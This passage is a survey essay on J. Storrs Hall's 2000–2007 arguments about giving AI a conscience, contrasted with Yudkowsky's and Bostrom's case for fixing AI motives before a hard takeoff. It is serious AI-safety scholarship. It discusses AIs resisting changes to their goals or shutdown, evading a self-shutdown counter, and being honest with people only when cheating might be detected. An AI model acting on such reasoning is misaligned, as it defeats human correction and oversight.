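# J. Storrs Hall on machine conscience and the gradual moral development of AI, 2000 to 2007

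## The question: must an AI's motives be right before it surpasses us?

John Storrs Hall is an American computer scientist who writes about nanotechnology. Between 2000 and 2007 he argued that people should build artificial intelligences with a conscience, meaning an inborn capacity to learn and obey moral rules, together with the rules themselves. He thought such machines could become better than their makers.

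Other writers in these years saw the problem as more urgent. They argued that the first AI to surpass human ability might do so within days and that nobody would be able to change its motives afterward, so its makers had to get them right beforehand. Hall wrote partly in reply to this argument. It has several parts, and a person can accept some without the others, so it takes some care to establish how much of it he rejected.

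### Hall and his texts

Hall received his doctorate in computer science from Rutgers University in 1994 and became a research fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in 1998, according to the biography printed with his 2006 lecture, *Ethics for Machines*. He drew on his earlier work in parallel processors, AI and robotics to study machines that copy themselves at the molecular scale, and had written a book on the subject, *Nanofuture*.

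Hall's argument about machine morality appears in four texts. The earliest is an essay, *Ethics for Machines* (2000), in which he begins with human morality and asks what it would take to give machines something like it. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation where Hall was a senior associate, posted a notice of the essay, *"Ethics for Machines" paper: Excellent*. The notice included a strong recommendation from the institute's chairman, Eric Drexler, and invited readers to say whether Hall should expand the essay into a book. Hall reused the title for the lecture he gave on 10 December 2006 at a colloquium in Melbourne Beach, Florida. The lecture is much shorter than the essay and addresses the narrower problem of how an AI that keeps redesigning itself could keep its good motives.

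The book, *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine*, came out in May 2007. Chapters 15 and 20 are available online. Chapter 20, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, deals with sudden takeoffs and the moral prospects of AI. *Self-improving AI* (2007), a journal paper that appeared online that September, is a version of chapter 7 and is about whether a machine can improve itself without limit.

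### The intelligence explosion, the singularity and hard takeoff

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician and a colleague of Alan Turing, described the feedback loop behind the debate. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In chapter 20, Hall quotes Good's passage but stops one sentence before that condition.

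The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge took up the loop in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and gave the event the name most people now use, the singularity. It is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and our existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also thought Good had not worried enough about controlling such a machine. He argued that confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to find a way out. Strict built-in rules would also fail, because rules tight enough to work would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He still hoped that people, who would begin the development of such machines,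 had some freedom to choose how it began, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

The explosion could be fast or slow, because each turn of Good's loop might take an afternoon or ten years. In the fast version, called a "hard takeoff," one AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability over days or hours.

### World model and utility function

In the lecture, Hall uses a simple model borrowed from chess programs to show where an AI's motives are located. A world model, M, predicts the result, M(a), of each possible action a. A utility function, U, scores how good each predicted result is. The machine then takes the action with the highest score, U(M(a)). Hall says no real mind works this way, because the world is too complicated, but he treats the habits and shortcuts of real minds as approximations to this model.

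A hypothetical robot has to carry a parcel across a garden. It can cut through the tulips, which takes two minutes and crushes them, or go round by the path, which takes five. Its utility function subtracts one point for each minute and ten points for crushed flowers. The short cut scores −12 and the path −5, so the robot takes the path. Without the penalty for flowers, the scores are −2 and −5, and the robot walks through the tulips. Its world model is the same in both cases. A better one would predict the damage more exactly, but it would not save the flowers, because the utility function would still not penalize crushing them.

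A mistake about the world is thus different from a mistake about what is worth wanting. The dispute over an AI's motives is about the utility function.

### The claim and its four parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was an early and very long statement of the claim, published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, and asked how to build one that would stay that way however far its abilities rose. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in a few pages in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In his journal paper, Hall names Bostrom and Vinge as writers who feared that a self-improving AI could arrive too quickly for people to guide it, and in chapter 20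 he names the Singularity Institute as a body that made such AIs a top concern.

The claim needs a short name, and "right motives beforehand" will do. It comes apart into four:

1. Starting motives matter: what an AI wants at the outset largely settles what it will do with its power.
2. There is a deadline: people must put those motives in place before the AI becomes superhuman.
3. There is no later correction: once it is superhuman, nobody can repair a mistake in what it wants.
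4. One system decides: a single AI, or the single project that builds it, settles the outcome for everyone.

Bostrom argues that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. A superintelligence's highest goal might be to serve humanity, or it might be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He grants that a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than we do, to the extent that reasoning can answer ethical questions. People could even ask it to work out what they meant by a request, but it would need the motivation to do so, and its designers choose its initial motives.

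The case for a deadline comes mostly from Yudkowsky. He wrote that whatever anybody means to do about friendliness "has to be done before the point where transhumanity is reached". He argued that when a takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the system has and how well it can rewrite its own code, not on how much progress its makers have made on its motives. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Eurisko did not take off, but Yudkowsky objected that its inability to do so had been the only safeguard when Lenat switched it on.

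Yudkowsky did propose a way to give programmers more time. A self-improving program that normally makes about 1,000 improvements a day could count those made without a programmer's approval. At 50,000, it would stop improving itself and call for help; at 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift. An AI clever enough to find the counter in its code would need its own reason to leave it there. On his account, then, the counter can postpone the deadline for getting an AI's motives right a little, but only if the AI is still fairly simple or already fairly cooperative.

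Two arguments support ruling out later correction. The first is that a superintelligence could, as Bostrom supposed, defeat any attempt to interfere with its highest goal. The second is that it would choose to resist, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. If the earlier robot, which has no penalty for crushed flowers, can predict that an engineer is coming to add one, it can also predict that it will then spend five minutes on every trip instead of two. Its current utility function rates the longer trip as worse, so it will keep the engineer out if it can. Bostrom presents the same reasoning as reassuring, since a machine that really has a friendly goal will not choose to get rid of it when doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. But this reasoning applies equally to a machine with a bad goal.

 

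*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the institute's theory, illustrates the bad case with a car factory. An AI whose fixed, highest goal is to paint cars green will resist a change to red, because its future self would then paint fewer cars green. The article proposes making the AI treat its goals as guesses about what its programmers intend. A correction then gives the AI information about its goal, so it has a reason to welcome the change. The article describes this as fairly easy to design, as long as somebody does it early.

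Under this remedy, the part of an AI that had to be right in advance was its wish to learn friendliness. Yudkowsky separated three tasks: getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, making it able to learn friendliness, and making it want to learn friendliness. He expected programmers to make errors, and he considered errors about particular decisions small risks if the AI could learn and wanted to. His slogan was "Get it right the first time", but he asked programmers only to avoid errors that nobody could recover from. He did not require a finished moral code before the first superhuman machine, so objections to that requirement address a stronger position than his.

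Yudkowsky's default picture was a single self-improving AI with potentially near-absolute physical power over the world. Bostrom was more guarded, writing that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" have no rival. Some of Yudkowsky's premises were safety margins, like designing a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. One of his premises, a very fast takeoff, was also what he thought most likely to happen. Yet he did not want a design that worked only if there was one AI. He listed a world of many AIs with different goals among the harder conditions a careful designer should plan for, since one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. He thought that raising whole populations of interacting, evolving AIs, as some proposed, would probably make friendliness substantially harder to achieve.

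The four parts depend on a hard takeoff to very different degrees. Starting motives would matter even if machines took a century to surpass us. The deadline, the ban on correction and the single winner are much more plausible if the takeoff is fast, because a takeoff of a few days would leave no time to notice a fault or for a rival to catch up. A slow rise would weaken those three parts but not refute them, because it too could end in a machine that nobody can correct.

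### The Prisoner's Dilemma

If one system does not decide everything, the outcome depends on how many systems treat one another, and for that Hall relied on a standard piece of game theory. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to cheat. With the usual payoffs the results are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
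|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You cheat | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If the other player cheats, you get 1 by cheating and nothing by cooperating. So in a single round you do better by cheating, whatever the other player does. The other player can reason the same way, so both cheat and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

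Hall wrote in 2000 that in many interactions among social animals, as in this game, the best choice for the individual conflicts with the best choice for the group. But the payoffs assume that each player can help or hurt the other, so the game doesn't describe a machine that can take all 5 points whatever anyone else does. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI would have its own advanced nanotechnology and a drastic advantage in power, and he warned that game theory might then not apply.

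## 2000: conscience as an evolved capacity that machines could be given

Hall thought that morality already gave people a way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who has learned that cheating is wrong will often cooperate even when they would gain by cheating. His 2000 essay explains how humans could have acquired this trait.

That May, Hall tried out the ideas at "Confronting Singularity", a weekend meeting in Palo Alto. He ran a session on whether people could build machines at least as ethical as themselves, according to the programme, the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). The Foresight Institute's notice (2000) followed in June. The 2007 book grew out of Hall's essay, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs "Josh" Hall*, and Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson reprinted the essay in their 2011 collection *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge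 University Press).

### Morality as a kind of grammar

Hall wrote that most people absorb moral rules from those around them, not from philosophy, and apply them without thinking, much as they apply the grammar of their first language. People are born able to learn a language, but which one they learn depends on where they grow up. Hall also accepted that the structure of the brain limits which grammars people can learn, and therefore how much languages can differ.

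He claimed the same for morals. People are born with a moral sense that predisposes them to learn moral rules and obey them, and they learn the moral code of their own culture. Codes vary from place to place, but they share much of their structure because the moral sense permits only certain kinds. Hall started from the "moral sense" philosophers of the Scottish Enlightenment, such as Adam Smith, and noted that more recent philosophers had drawn similar comparisons between morals and language.

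Hall extended the analogy to improvised languages. When people with no common language have to deal with one another, they make up a rough one, called a pidgin, which their children turn into a full language, called a creole. Hall expected a group without a suitable moral code to produce "moral pidgins" and "moral creoles" in the same way.

Hall saw that the analogy between morality and language fails in one respect. It makes no difference whether people say "red" or "rouge" so long as they agree, but moral rules are less arbitrary, because part of their purpose is to make people do things they would not otherwise do. People are not tempted to put verbs in the wrong place, so a capacity for language does not need the power to override self-interest, but a moral sense does. Hall inferred that the mind must handle moral rules differently from practical advice, since people drop practical advice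 when it stops benefiting them.

The analogy suggests building a conscience by building a learner and letting it pick up the rules. Hall also took it as a warning about the difficulty, because computer scientists had spent fifty years trying to get machines to understand language, with slow and frustrating progress, and hardly anybody had worked on machine ethics. Computers have since learned language from huge amounts of text, without anyone programming in a grammar, so teaching a machine what the moral rules are may be easier than Hall feared. His theory also requires the machine to obey them, which is a separate problem.

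### How a code can be "smarter than the people"

Suppose a farming village has an old rule that every family must leave its strip of the common land unplanted one year in four. Nobody knows what the rule is for. The village reassigns the strips each year, so a clever and selfish farmer would plant anyway, take the extra harvest and leave the exhausted soil to someone else. But the unplanted years let the soil recover, and after a century the village has more people and more grain than its neighbours, who copy its customs or lose their land to it.

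The invented village illustrates Hall's two reasons why moral rules are useful. One is the conflict between individual and group in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other is that, before modern science, people did not understand many effects of their actions, so a rule could be right where common sense was wrong.

In Hall's account, such rules develop through culture, while the moral sense that leads people to follow them is inherited. The rules could start out more or less at random. Some help the groups that follow them and some do harm, and the helpful ones spread as groups grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. This doesn't require whole groups to survive or die out because of their morals, though Hall thought that could happen. If the rules do more good than harm on average, natural selection favours people with an inborn tendency to "follow the rules, and kill those who break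 them".

This is why Hall wrote that "the codes are smarter than the people are". The village's rule about empty fields contains knowledge of soil that no villager has.

Hall's theory also implies that a moral code will contain junk, as a genome does, in the form of rules that never helped or hurt much and got carried along with the rest. Hall said the theory also requires people to feel that right and wrong are much deeper than custom, because a rule they felt free to drop would not survive generations of temptation. Finally, selection needs competition, so once a culture dominates its surroundings, its rules go on mutating but nothing weeds out the bad mutations. Hall tentatively suggested that this helps explain the decline of Rome and of dynastic China.

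### Hall's quarrel with relativism, Mill, Kant and Rawls

Hall called his theory "ethical evolution" and placed it between relativism and the belief in one perfect moral code. He rejected the relativist view that no culture's code is really better than another's, because selection can only work if some codes are better than others. But he also thought a code can only be fit for its circumstances, so there is no one perfect code, just as there is no one perfect animal.

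Utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill judge actions by their results. In ethical evolution, results shape the moral code over many generations, but individuals follow its rules whatever the results. Hall imagined a people who give up their rules and instead each do whatever best serves everyone's prosperity and security. He objected that humans evolved to obey rules, not to make this sort of calculation, and that the discarded rules would reflect more knowledge than the people had. For example, a villager who reasons about the common good but knows no soil science will vote to plant every field instead of leaving some fallow.

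Hall called the idea that modern science could replace old moral codes seductive and dangerous, and blamed it for catastrophes including certain experiments with socialism. When people revise their own morals, he wrote, they begin by bringing them into line with their self-interest. He also thought that much of the wisdom in old codes concerns the mathematics of how self-interested agents deal with one another, which had not changed since the Pharaohs. He allowed, however, that computer simulations might one day serve as "moral instrumentation" and give a scientific utilitarianism a better chance.

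The appeal to the Pharaohs is weaker for machines than for people. The mathematics may be permanent, but its results depend on the players. A program might copy itself a thousand times overnight or inspect another program's code before making a deal, and no old human moral code evolved to handle that.

Immanuel Kant's test was to act only on a rule that you could will as a universal law. Hall thought the test depended entirely on what "universal" meant, since a law that everybody must put the needs of red-haired white men first does, in a sense, apply to everybody. He had a related doubt about the "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. Hall noted that it was one of the few moral principles written with superhuman minds in mind, but its authority seemed to him to rest on the same sort of Kantian logic. A machine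 that had no superiors and expected none would also have no selfish reason to follow the rule.

Hall spent longest on John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which place in it they would occupy. Rawls argued that they should compare societies by their worst positions and choose the one whose worst position is best. To see what Hall disliked in this, take two societies with ten positions each:

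| | Nine positions | The tenth position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 100 each | 10 | 91 |
| Society B | 20 each | 20 | 20 |

Rawls's rule selects B, because 20 is better than 10. Hall objected that this caution makes sense against an opponent who will put you in the worst place available, but Rawls's set-up assigns places at random. You should therefore go by the average and choose A.

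Rawls answered that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places, and that the worst place in some societies might be one that nobody could accept. Hall knew of this answer and found it unsuccessful, but it is better than he allowed. "Random" doesn't mean "equally likely", and Hall needs equal chances, or some other known odds, to get his average.

Hall's more original point concerns who is behind the veil. A world in which every family has a staff of robot servants looks less attractive if you might turn out to be one of the robots. On this view, it would seem wrong to give a moral sense to a machine that mows lawns perfectly well without one, because you might then turn out to be that machine. But adding wise and kind machines, superior to humans in every way, would improve the bargain for everybody, since you might be one of them, and if you were not,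 they would look after you. Hall saw no drawback except envy, but his example assumed that the machines would be kind.

Hall concluded that most older theories assume a single kind of moral agent, a generic human, while evolved codes already assign different rights and duties to children and adults, or to fellows and strangers. He thought even dogs had some sense of right and wrong. He therefore considered his theory better suited to a world of many unequal minds.

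### Governments and corporations as machines without a conscience

Hall used the word "machine" very broadly. A computer program matters for how it responds to what it senses, and it can respond the same way on many kinds of hardware. A large program is often a set of rules of the form "if this, then that". Hall argued that the United States government is a machine in this sense, although its parts are people. A clerk establishes the facts of a case, the "if", and the law determines what happens next, whatever the clerk might think. Bureaucracies and computer programs are both notorious for lacking common sense.

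Hall didn't intend this as an insult to government. He pointed out that the worst governments of the twentieth century were under the personal control of men such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, while liberal democracies ran more by themselves and did less evil. The comparison is loose, since Stalin also needed a vast bureaucracy, and voters and courts restrain democracies. But it shows that he had no general preference for human control over machines.

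Corporations worried him more. The law requires a corporation to try to make a profit, and its only other duty seems to be to obey laws it often helps to write. We would think badly of a person whose only scruple was to stay within the law. Hall wrote that corporations have no "ethical organs" that make them learn the standards of those around them and keep to those standards at their own expense. He thought a crisis might be near as they grew in power but not in moral wisdom. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that corporations would turn into superhuman robots with a permanent core of tested principles, which Moravec called a constitution and Hall preferred to call a conscience.

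People had held a machine's designer or operator responsible for what it did. Hall expected this to stop working because many people, and eventually other machines, would contribute to a machine's behaviour without any of them foreseeing it. If nobody outside the machine can answer for what it does, some of the restraint on its behaviour has to come from within the machine.

### Why a special rule protecting humans would fail

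Hall opened his essay with the First Law of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. He argued against restraining AI with such orders, because a machine much smarter than its programmers will find any loophole or alternative reading, and will reprogram itself if it has to. In the notes for his session at the May meeting, Hall observed that Asimov's own robots ended up reinterpreting their Laws, and that corporations hire the finest minds available to get around the tax code. He thought it silly to expect anything else of a superhuman AI.

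Hall instead wanted a universal ethics, as valuable to the machines as to us. A machine has a motive to get around a rule that benefits only humans, but less of a motive to get around one it needs for its own dealings. This is especially true once it starts building machines smarter than itself, which puts it in the position its makers were in.

In the tax comparison, a company looks for loopholes because it wants to keep its money, and it would have no use for them if it wanted to fund the government. The argument therefore depends on a machine wanting to be rid of a special rule as well as being clever enough to defeat it. Yudkowsky tried to remove that wish in his designs of the following year.

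Hall's own remedy has a similar gap. He defined moral rules as ones that push individuals to act against their perceived interests, so a machine would sometimes have a motive to get around its conscience, universal or not. Hall replied that machines as smart as we are would see why intelligent creatures need morality and would "thank us". But they need it because a society does better when its members have consciences. A selfish machine could agree with that and still want every conscience except its own, just as each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would like the other to cooperate. Hall's argument works only if the machine already cares about being good. In 2006 he returned to the question of whether such a motive would last through repeated redesign.

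### Why not let machines evolve consciences on their own?

If consciences evolved in humans because they were useful, they ought to evolve in machines too, and Hall thought that in the long run they would. He still opposed leaving the matter to evolution, because he did not "want to wait". Many societies of AIs would arise, and most would die off because their primitive ethics left them wasting their time fighting one another, as he thought corporations already did. The societies that had stumbled on sound moral rules would prosper only after many civilisations had risen and fallen.

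Waiting for machines to evolve a conscience would be dangerous as well as slow. Hall did not say where people would be while civilisations of superhuman machines fought and collapsed, but it is hard to imagine they would be safe. Machines at the start of this process would be superhuman sociopaths, and in the same essay Hall called building those "a blatantly stupid thing to do".

The process also needs many societies. Hall's remark about Rome implies that a culture without serious rivals loses the pressure that keeps its morals sound. If one AI took over everything, it would have no rivals from the start, and on Hall's theory no selection between moral codes would ever improve it. The argument that machines will become moral by evolving therefore doesn't help in the case that most worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Hall later put much more emphasis on cooperation among many AIs, using Robert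 Axelrod's computer tournaments.

Hall wanted people to work out how their own moral sense operates, in enough technical detail to build something like it. He said they would need the same knowledge once they could edit their own biology.

### The duty to build our moral superiors

Beyond arguing that conscience would make machines safe, Hall concluded that people have a duty to build machines that exceed them morally as well as intellectually, if they can. He reasoned that whatever duties people have to the future involve looking after things they value, such as the arts, scientific knowledge and the living world. Morally better beings would value those things more and take better care of them. He thought it "the height of arrogance" to suppose that nothing could be morally better than humans.

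The argument is decent if "morally better" means better at caring for what we care about. Then the second step is nearly true by definition, and the only difficulty is knowing whether we have built such a being. But in Hall's own theory the overall good is "the fitness or dynamism of the society". A machine could follow a code that greatly increased the dynamism of a society of machines without caring about paintings or rainforests.

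Philosophers who discuss the moral enhancement of humans have met the same problem. Rakić argues that we have a duty to create "postpersons", beings with a higher moral status than ours, if they are also morally enhanced. Nicholas Agar had objected that postpersons might sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit. Rakić answers that ordinary people already have scruples about wiping out species of lower moral status, so morally better beings would be even less likely to wipe us out. He adds that if they did decide to, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive.

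Hall did not go that far. He expected that "we will be better for having created them". But Rakić's second argument shows that whether the machines will be good is a separate question from whether they will be good for us. Someone could believe that the machines will be good and still have strong reason to fear them.

### Is a code good because its group prospers?

*Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, by Peter Voss, attacked the essay's foundations most directly. Voss, an AI researcher, had led a session on the risks of runaway AI at the same meeting in May. He complained that Hall never clearly defined or justified "group dynamism", the goal his theory relied on, and that Hall confused description with prescription. He also objected to Hall's dismissal of self-interest and common sense, and thought Hall had neglected the importance of intelligence and consciousness to morality.

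I think the complaint about description and prescription is right, on the plainest reading of the essay's own examples. Hall explains why groups with certain codes survive, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to obey those codes. He measures a society's success partly by its numbers, its military power and its ability to spread its ideas, and an empire that lives by conquest and slave labour can do very well on all of these. Hall himself says slavery was common under codes that proved viable.

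Hall could reply that slave societies eventually lost to freer ones. They may have, but this would make the wrongness of slavery depend on who won, and if the slaveholders had won, his theory would imply that they were right. Hall doesn't really judge this way himself. He calls governments that murdered millions of their own people evil without first considering whether they were growing. His treatment of corporations is similarly inconsistent. He says it is probably moral for them to exist because societies that have them have been more dynamic, but a few paragraphs later he fears them because they have no conscience.

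Ethical evolution is more convincing as an explanation of where consciences come from, and as a source of hints for building one, than as a guide to what a conscience should value. The builder still has to decide that on other grounds.

Voss sketched an alternative in the essay *Ethics for Transhumans*, proposing to derive morality by reason. In a later article, Voss (2006) expected intelligent machines to make people more moral by helping them think through the consequences of their choices. He also expected the machines to lack the primitive survival instincts that often get in the way of good behaviour. This is roughly the opposite of Hall's view in 2000, which was that evolution had put wisdom into our moral instincts and that reasoning tends to argue it away.

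Thinking harder about consequences does prevent some stupid wars, but it also makes a person with bad aims more effective. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett argue, much as Bostrom did, that an AI which becomes more intelligent need not become more moral. Even without a survival instinct, a machine could still have other goals that do harm.

### Would a code that evolved among machines protect humans?

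Hall saw a pressure in history toward wider moral circles, provided that opposing forces, such as competition for resources, were not too strong. Groups that can unite under one moral code gain in trade and security, and people had gradually extended their concern to other races, to animals and to whole ecosystems.

The condition could easily fail for humans among superhuman machines. Suppose a society of machines gains 1 unit a year by trading with people and could gain 10 by taking over the land they live on. A code that protects people then leaves the society 9 units a year worse off. Societies that drop the protection will grow faster, and on Hall's account their code will spread. If trade were worth 10 and the land 1, the same process would favour protecting us. We can't tell from the theory which figures to expect, but human work would presumably be worth less to the machines as they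 improved, while they could still use land and energy.

More cooperation inside a group can harm those outside it. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, gives the example of a drug that makes individuals more willing to cooperate. It could lead to conflict between groups, because it can also make people more partial to their own side. Similarly, machines that cooperate well with one another might treat humans as outsiders.

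The best evidence for Hall's view is that humans protect some creatures that can offer them nothing in return, and even spend money to save little-known frog species. But humans also keep billions of chickens in cages, so a weaker species would be unwise to rely on such protection.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, thought that the long trend toward human equality depended on people having roughly equal intelligence, a condition that intelligent machines would end. He saw one advantage in being able to design the motives of machines, since we have to accept the competitive motives that evolution gave humans. Hall's plan to build consciences uses the same advantage. Since he ruled out special rules in our favour, the consciences would need a general rule about how the strong should treat the weak, which is the rule a society of equals has least need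 to evolve.

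## 2006: keeping good motives through repeated redesign

Hall's 2000 plan works only if the machine already cares about being good. In his December 2006 lecture, he took up the question of why it should keep caring as it repeatedly redesigns itself.

Hall told his audience that artificial intelligence did not exist yet. Programs that played chess or drove cars had what he called artificial skills. When a person takes up chess, the intelligent part is the learning, and programmers had done that part for the chess program. Hall expected that within about ten years "autogenous" machines would start to learn for themselves and understand the world in ways their makers did not.

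### Why an AI can test its beliefs but not its values

An autogenous AI can improve its world model by doing science. If the parcel robot predicts that the garden path takes five minutes and the trip takes seven, it can correct its model. It has no similar way to correct its utility function. The robot can predict what it would do with different values, but it can only score the result with its old utility function.

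Let U be the robot's present utility function and V a proposed replacement. If the robot keeps U, it will take the action that scores highest under U. If it adopts V, it will take the action that scores highest under V. The robot has to compare these two outcomes while it still has U, so it judges both by U, and by that standard adopting V can at best tie with keeping U.

This is why the robot that counts only minutes would reject a penalty for crushed flowers. A robot that started with the penalty would also refuse to drop it, because its own function scores the short cut at −12 and the path at −5. Both robots calculate correctly, but neither can tell from its calculations whether the other has better values.

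Hall also worried that a mind might outgrow its values. He cited Vinge, who had asked how much sympathy a mind that had grown great could still feel for the mind it started as. The concepts in the old utility function may no longer fit what the AI understands. For example, a robot's first world model might recognise a flower as a patch of red or yellow on a green stalk, while a later model might describe roots, buds and seasons. The old function doesn't specify whether a tulip bulb under the soil in January counts as a flower, though the gardener would certainly mind if the robot dug it up. The robot has to decide, and its decision slightly changes what it values.

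Hall said that people get through such changes. Our morality when we were children was roughly "mine, mine, mine", and we now make subtler judgments because we understand more. He wanted machines to be able to grow in the same way.

The comparison with children is more awkward for Hall than he acknowledged. If a selfish two-year-old were offered a pill that would make her want to share her toys, and she understood the offer, she would refuse it for the same reason that the robot refuses to care about tulips. Children become less selfish partly because, unlike an AI that redesigns itself, they aren't given the choice. Their brains mature, and their parents scold them and set an example.

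Hall's theory of 2000 offered a possible solution. In it, a moral sense makes people want to learn the right rules, so they can change their rules without changing that motive. In the model's terms, the utility function would favour doing what is right, and the world model would hold the machine's best guess about what that is, which evidence could improve. The Singularity Institute's 2001 introduction had proposed much the same for an AI's goals. In the lecture, Hall instead looked for traits that would last through every redesign.

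### The traits Hall expected to last

Mathematicians call a property invariant if it stays the same while the thing that has it changes. A triangle's area, for example, is the same after the triangle is moved or rotated. Hall, who had trained as a mathematician, wanted to find the properties of a mind that stay the same when an AI is redesigned. He meant both an AI that builds a successor and one that rewrites itself, which he considered equivalent for this purpose. Hall said designers should find the invariants and "start them out with good versions", so at least this part of the work has to be done before the machine begins to grow.

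Hall's first invariant was the love of knowledge. A machine with a more accurate world model makes better choices whatever its goals, so it has a reason to keep learning and to build successors that learn. Hall cited Socrates, who supposedly thought knowledge was the key to good and evil. Hall doubted it was the only key but thought it a good one.

Hall next traced self-interest to competition between designs. Engineers copied the steam engines that worked better and dropped the rest, so engines evolved to work better. Once AIs help to design other AIs, he argued, an AI that wants its own ideas in the next generation will have an edge over one that leaves the choice to people. He called this a watershed in the not-too-distant future and said it would happen whether people liked it or not.

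Hall thought a self-interested AI could still have good reason to behave well, especially if its makers had taught it about the moral ladder, the pattern in which slightly nicer strategies spread through a population. It would also want to be able to guarantee its trustworthiness, for instance by publishing the code of its utility function. AIs that could do this would form working partnerships quickly, without the mutual suspicion that slows people down.

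The last invariant in the lecture was a long planning horizon, which Hall illustrated with early chess programs. A program that looks only one move ahead counts taking a pawn with its queen as a gain, even when the other player will take the queen on the next move. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, the program calculates a gain of 1 point but ends up 8 points down. Programmers called this the horizon effect.

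Hall thought cheating was often the same sort of mistake, because a short-sighted planner takes into account the immediate gain but not the later punishment. Intelligent neighbours are more likely to detect cheating, so a far-sighted machine among them has more reason to be honest. It could learn the general rule that honesty is the best policy and store it in its world model as a statement about what usually happens, without having to predict how each lie would be discovered.

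In chapter 20 of the 2007 book, Hall kept self-interest and trustworthiness as candidates. He added an understanding of economics and game theory, because an AI that has it is unlikely to consider forgetting it an improvement. He added intelligence for the same reason, and also the absence of "berserker" emotions, such as a thirst for revenge at any cost.

Such emotions can deter theft. Stolen goods may not be worth a chase across the mountains, so a calculating victim would often let the thief go, and thieves would know it. A victim who will chase them regardless is a better deterrent. Hall thought that police deter theft with less waste, and that AIs could find still better ways to bind themselves. He also wrote that the emotion would not work as a guarantee in a self-improving AI, because the AI could edit it out.

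### Would redesign really keep them?

The argument is good for knowledge and planning, but it shows only that a machine will keep learning when learning serves its other goals, not that it will love knowledge. For example, a robot has no further reason to study the garden's tulips once it knows the garden well enough to deliver its parcels.

Planning also takes computation. A typical chess position allows about thirty moves, so looking ten moves ahead by brute force means examining some 590 trillion sequences. A machine will extend its horizon only as far as the benefit justifies the extra computation, and may rely on shortcuts beyond that. Hall's argument about dishonesty also requires the machine both to foresee the far future, which depends on its world model, and to care what happens then, which depends on its utility function. A machine that foresees punishment in fifty years may not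 care about anything so distant.

Self-interest will probably last too. In chapter 20 Hall gave a second argument for this, which doesn't depend on evolution. If two agents can use the same resource and their goals differ at all, each can pursue its own goals better if it controls the resource. This holds even if both are programmed to seek the good of humanity, because they may disagree about what that is. But the self-interest that follows from having a goal is limited. An AI devoted to curing malaria would try to survive in order to cure malaria, and would shut down in favour of a successor that could do it better. The self-interest that comes from competition between designs has no such limit, because competition favours whatever gets copied.

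Trustworthiness is the weakest item on the list. Nearly any agent would like others to believe its promises, so redesign would tend to keep the ability to make believable ones. But keeping a promise means giving something up when the agent is tempted to break it, and by Hall's own point about revenge, an AI that can edit out its thirst for revenge can also edit out its habit of keeping its word. It could publish its utility function and later run a different one. A guarantee would hold only if others could go on inspecting the machine, or if the machine could not change some part of itself, and neither of those conditions is a trait of its character.

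### Would they protect anyone?

If the minute-counting robot had every trait on Hall's list, it would study the garden, plan its routes for the year, understand economics and never lose its temper, but it would still walk through the tulips. Bostrom's paperclip maker would also have reason to acquire all these traits, because they would help it make more paperclips.

Hall's way of finding invariants has a problem that adding more traits of the same kind would not fix. He argued that a machine will keep the love of knowledge because it helps with any goals the machine has, but a trait kept for that reason also helps with bad goals.

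Self-interest does offer some protection. Hall pointed out that a creature with no self-interest is hard to punish and might act at random or purely to destroy, while a self-interested one gives the community "both a carrot and a stick". This advantage depends on the community being able to threaten a punishment the machine fears. If a machine would gain 5 from a theft and lose 20 if discovered, the theft is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below one in four. Among machines as clever as itself, the chance might be one in two, and the machine stays honest. If only people are watching, it might be one in a hundred. A machine that looks further ahead can better judge which thefts are dangerous and which are safe. Hall's argument therefore gives AIs a reason to be honest with one another, but a reason to be honest with people only if other AIs would punish them for cheating people.

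Hall didn't claim that his list was complete. He told his audience that the really important part of the talk was the idea of looking for invariants. People would want a trait that lasts and also favours them, and his account of the learning AI suggests an obvious one, the utility function. If a machine never has grounds to replace its utility function, then a machine that cares about people will go on caring about them. Hall left the utility function off his list. He wanted motives to grow, and a machine that guards its present motives will not let them change.

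### Omohundro's drives

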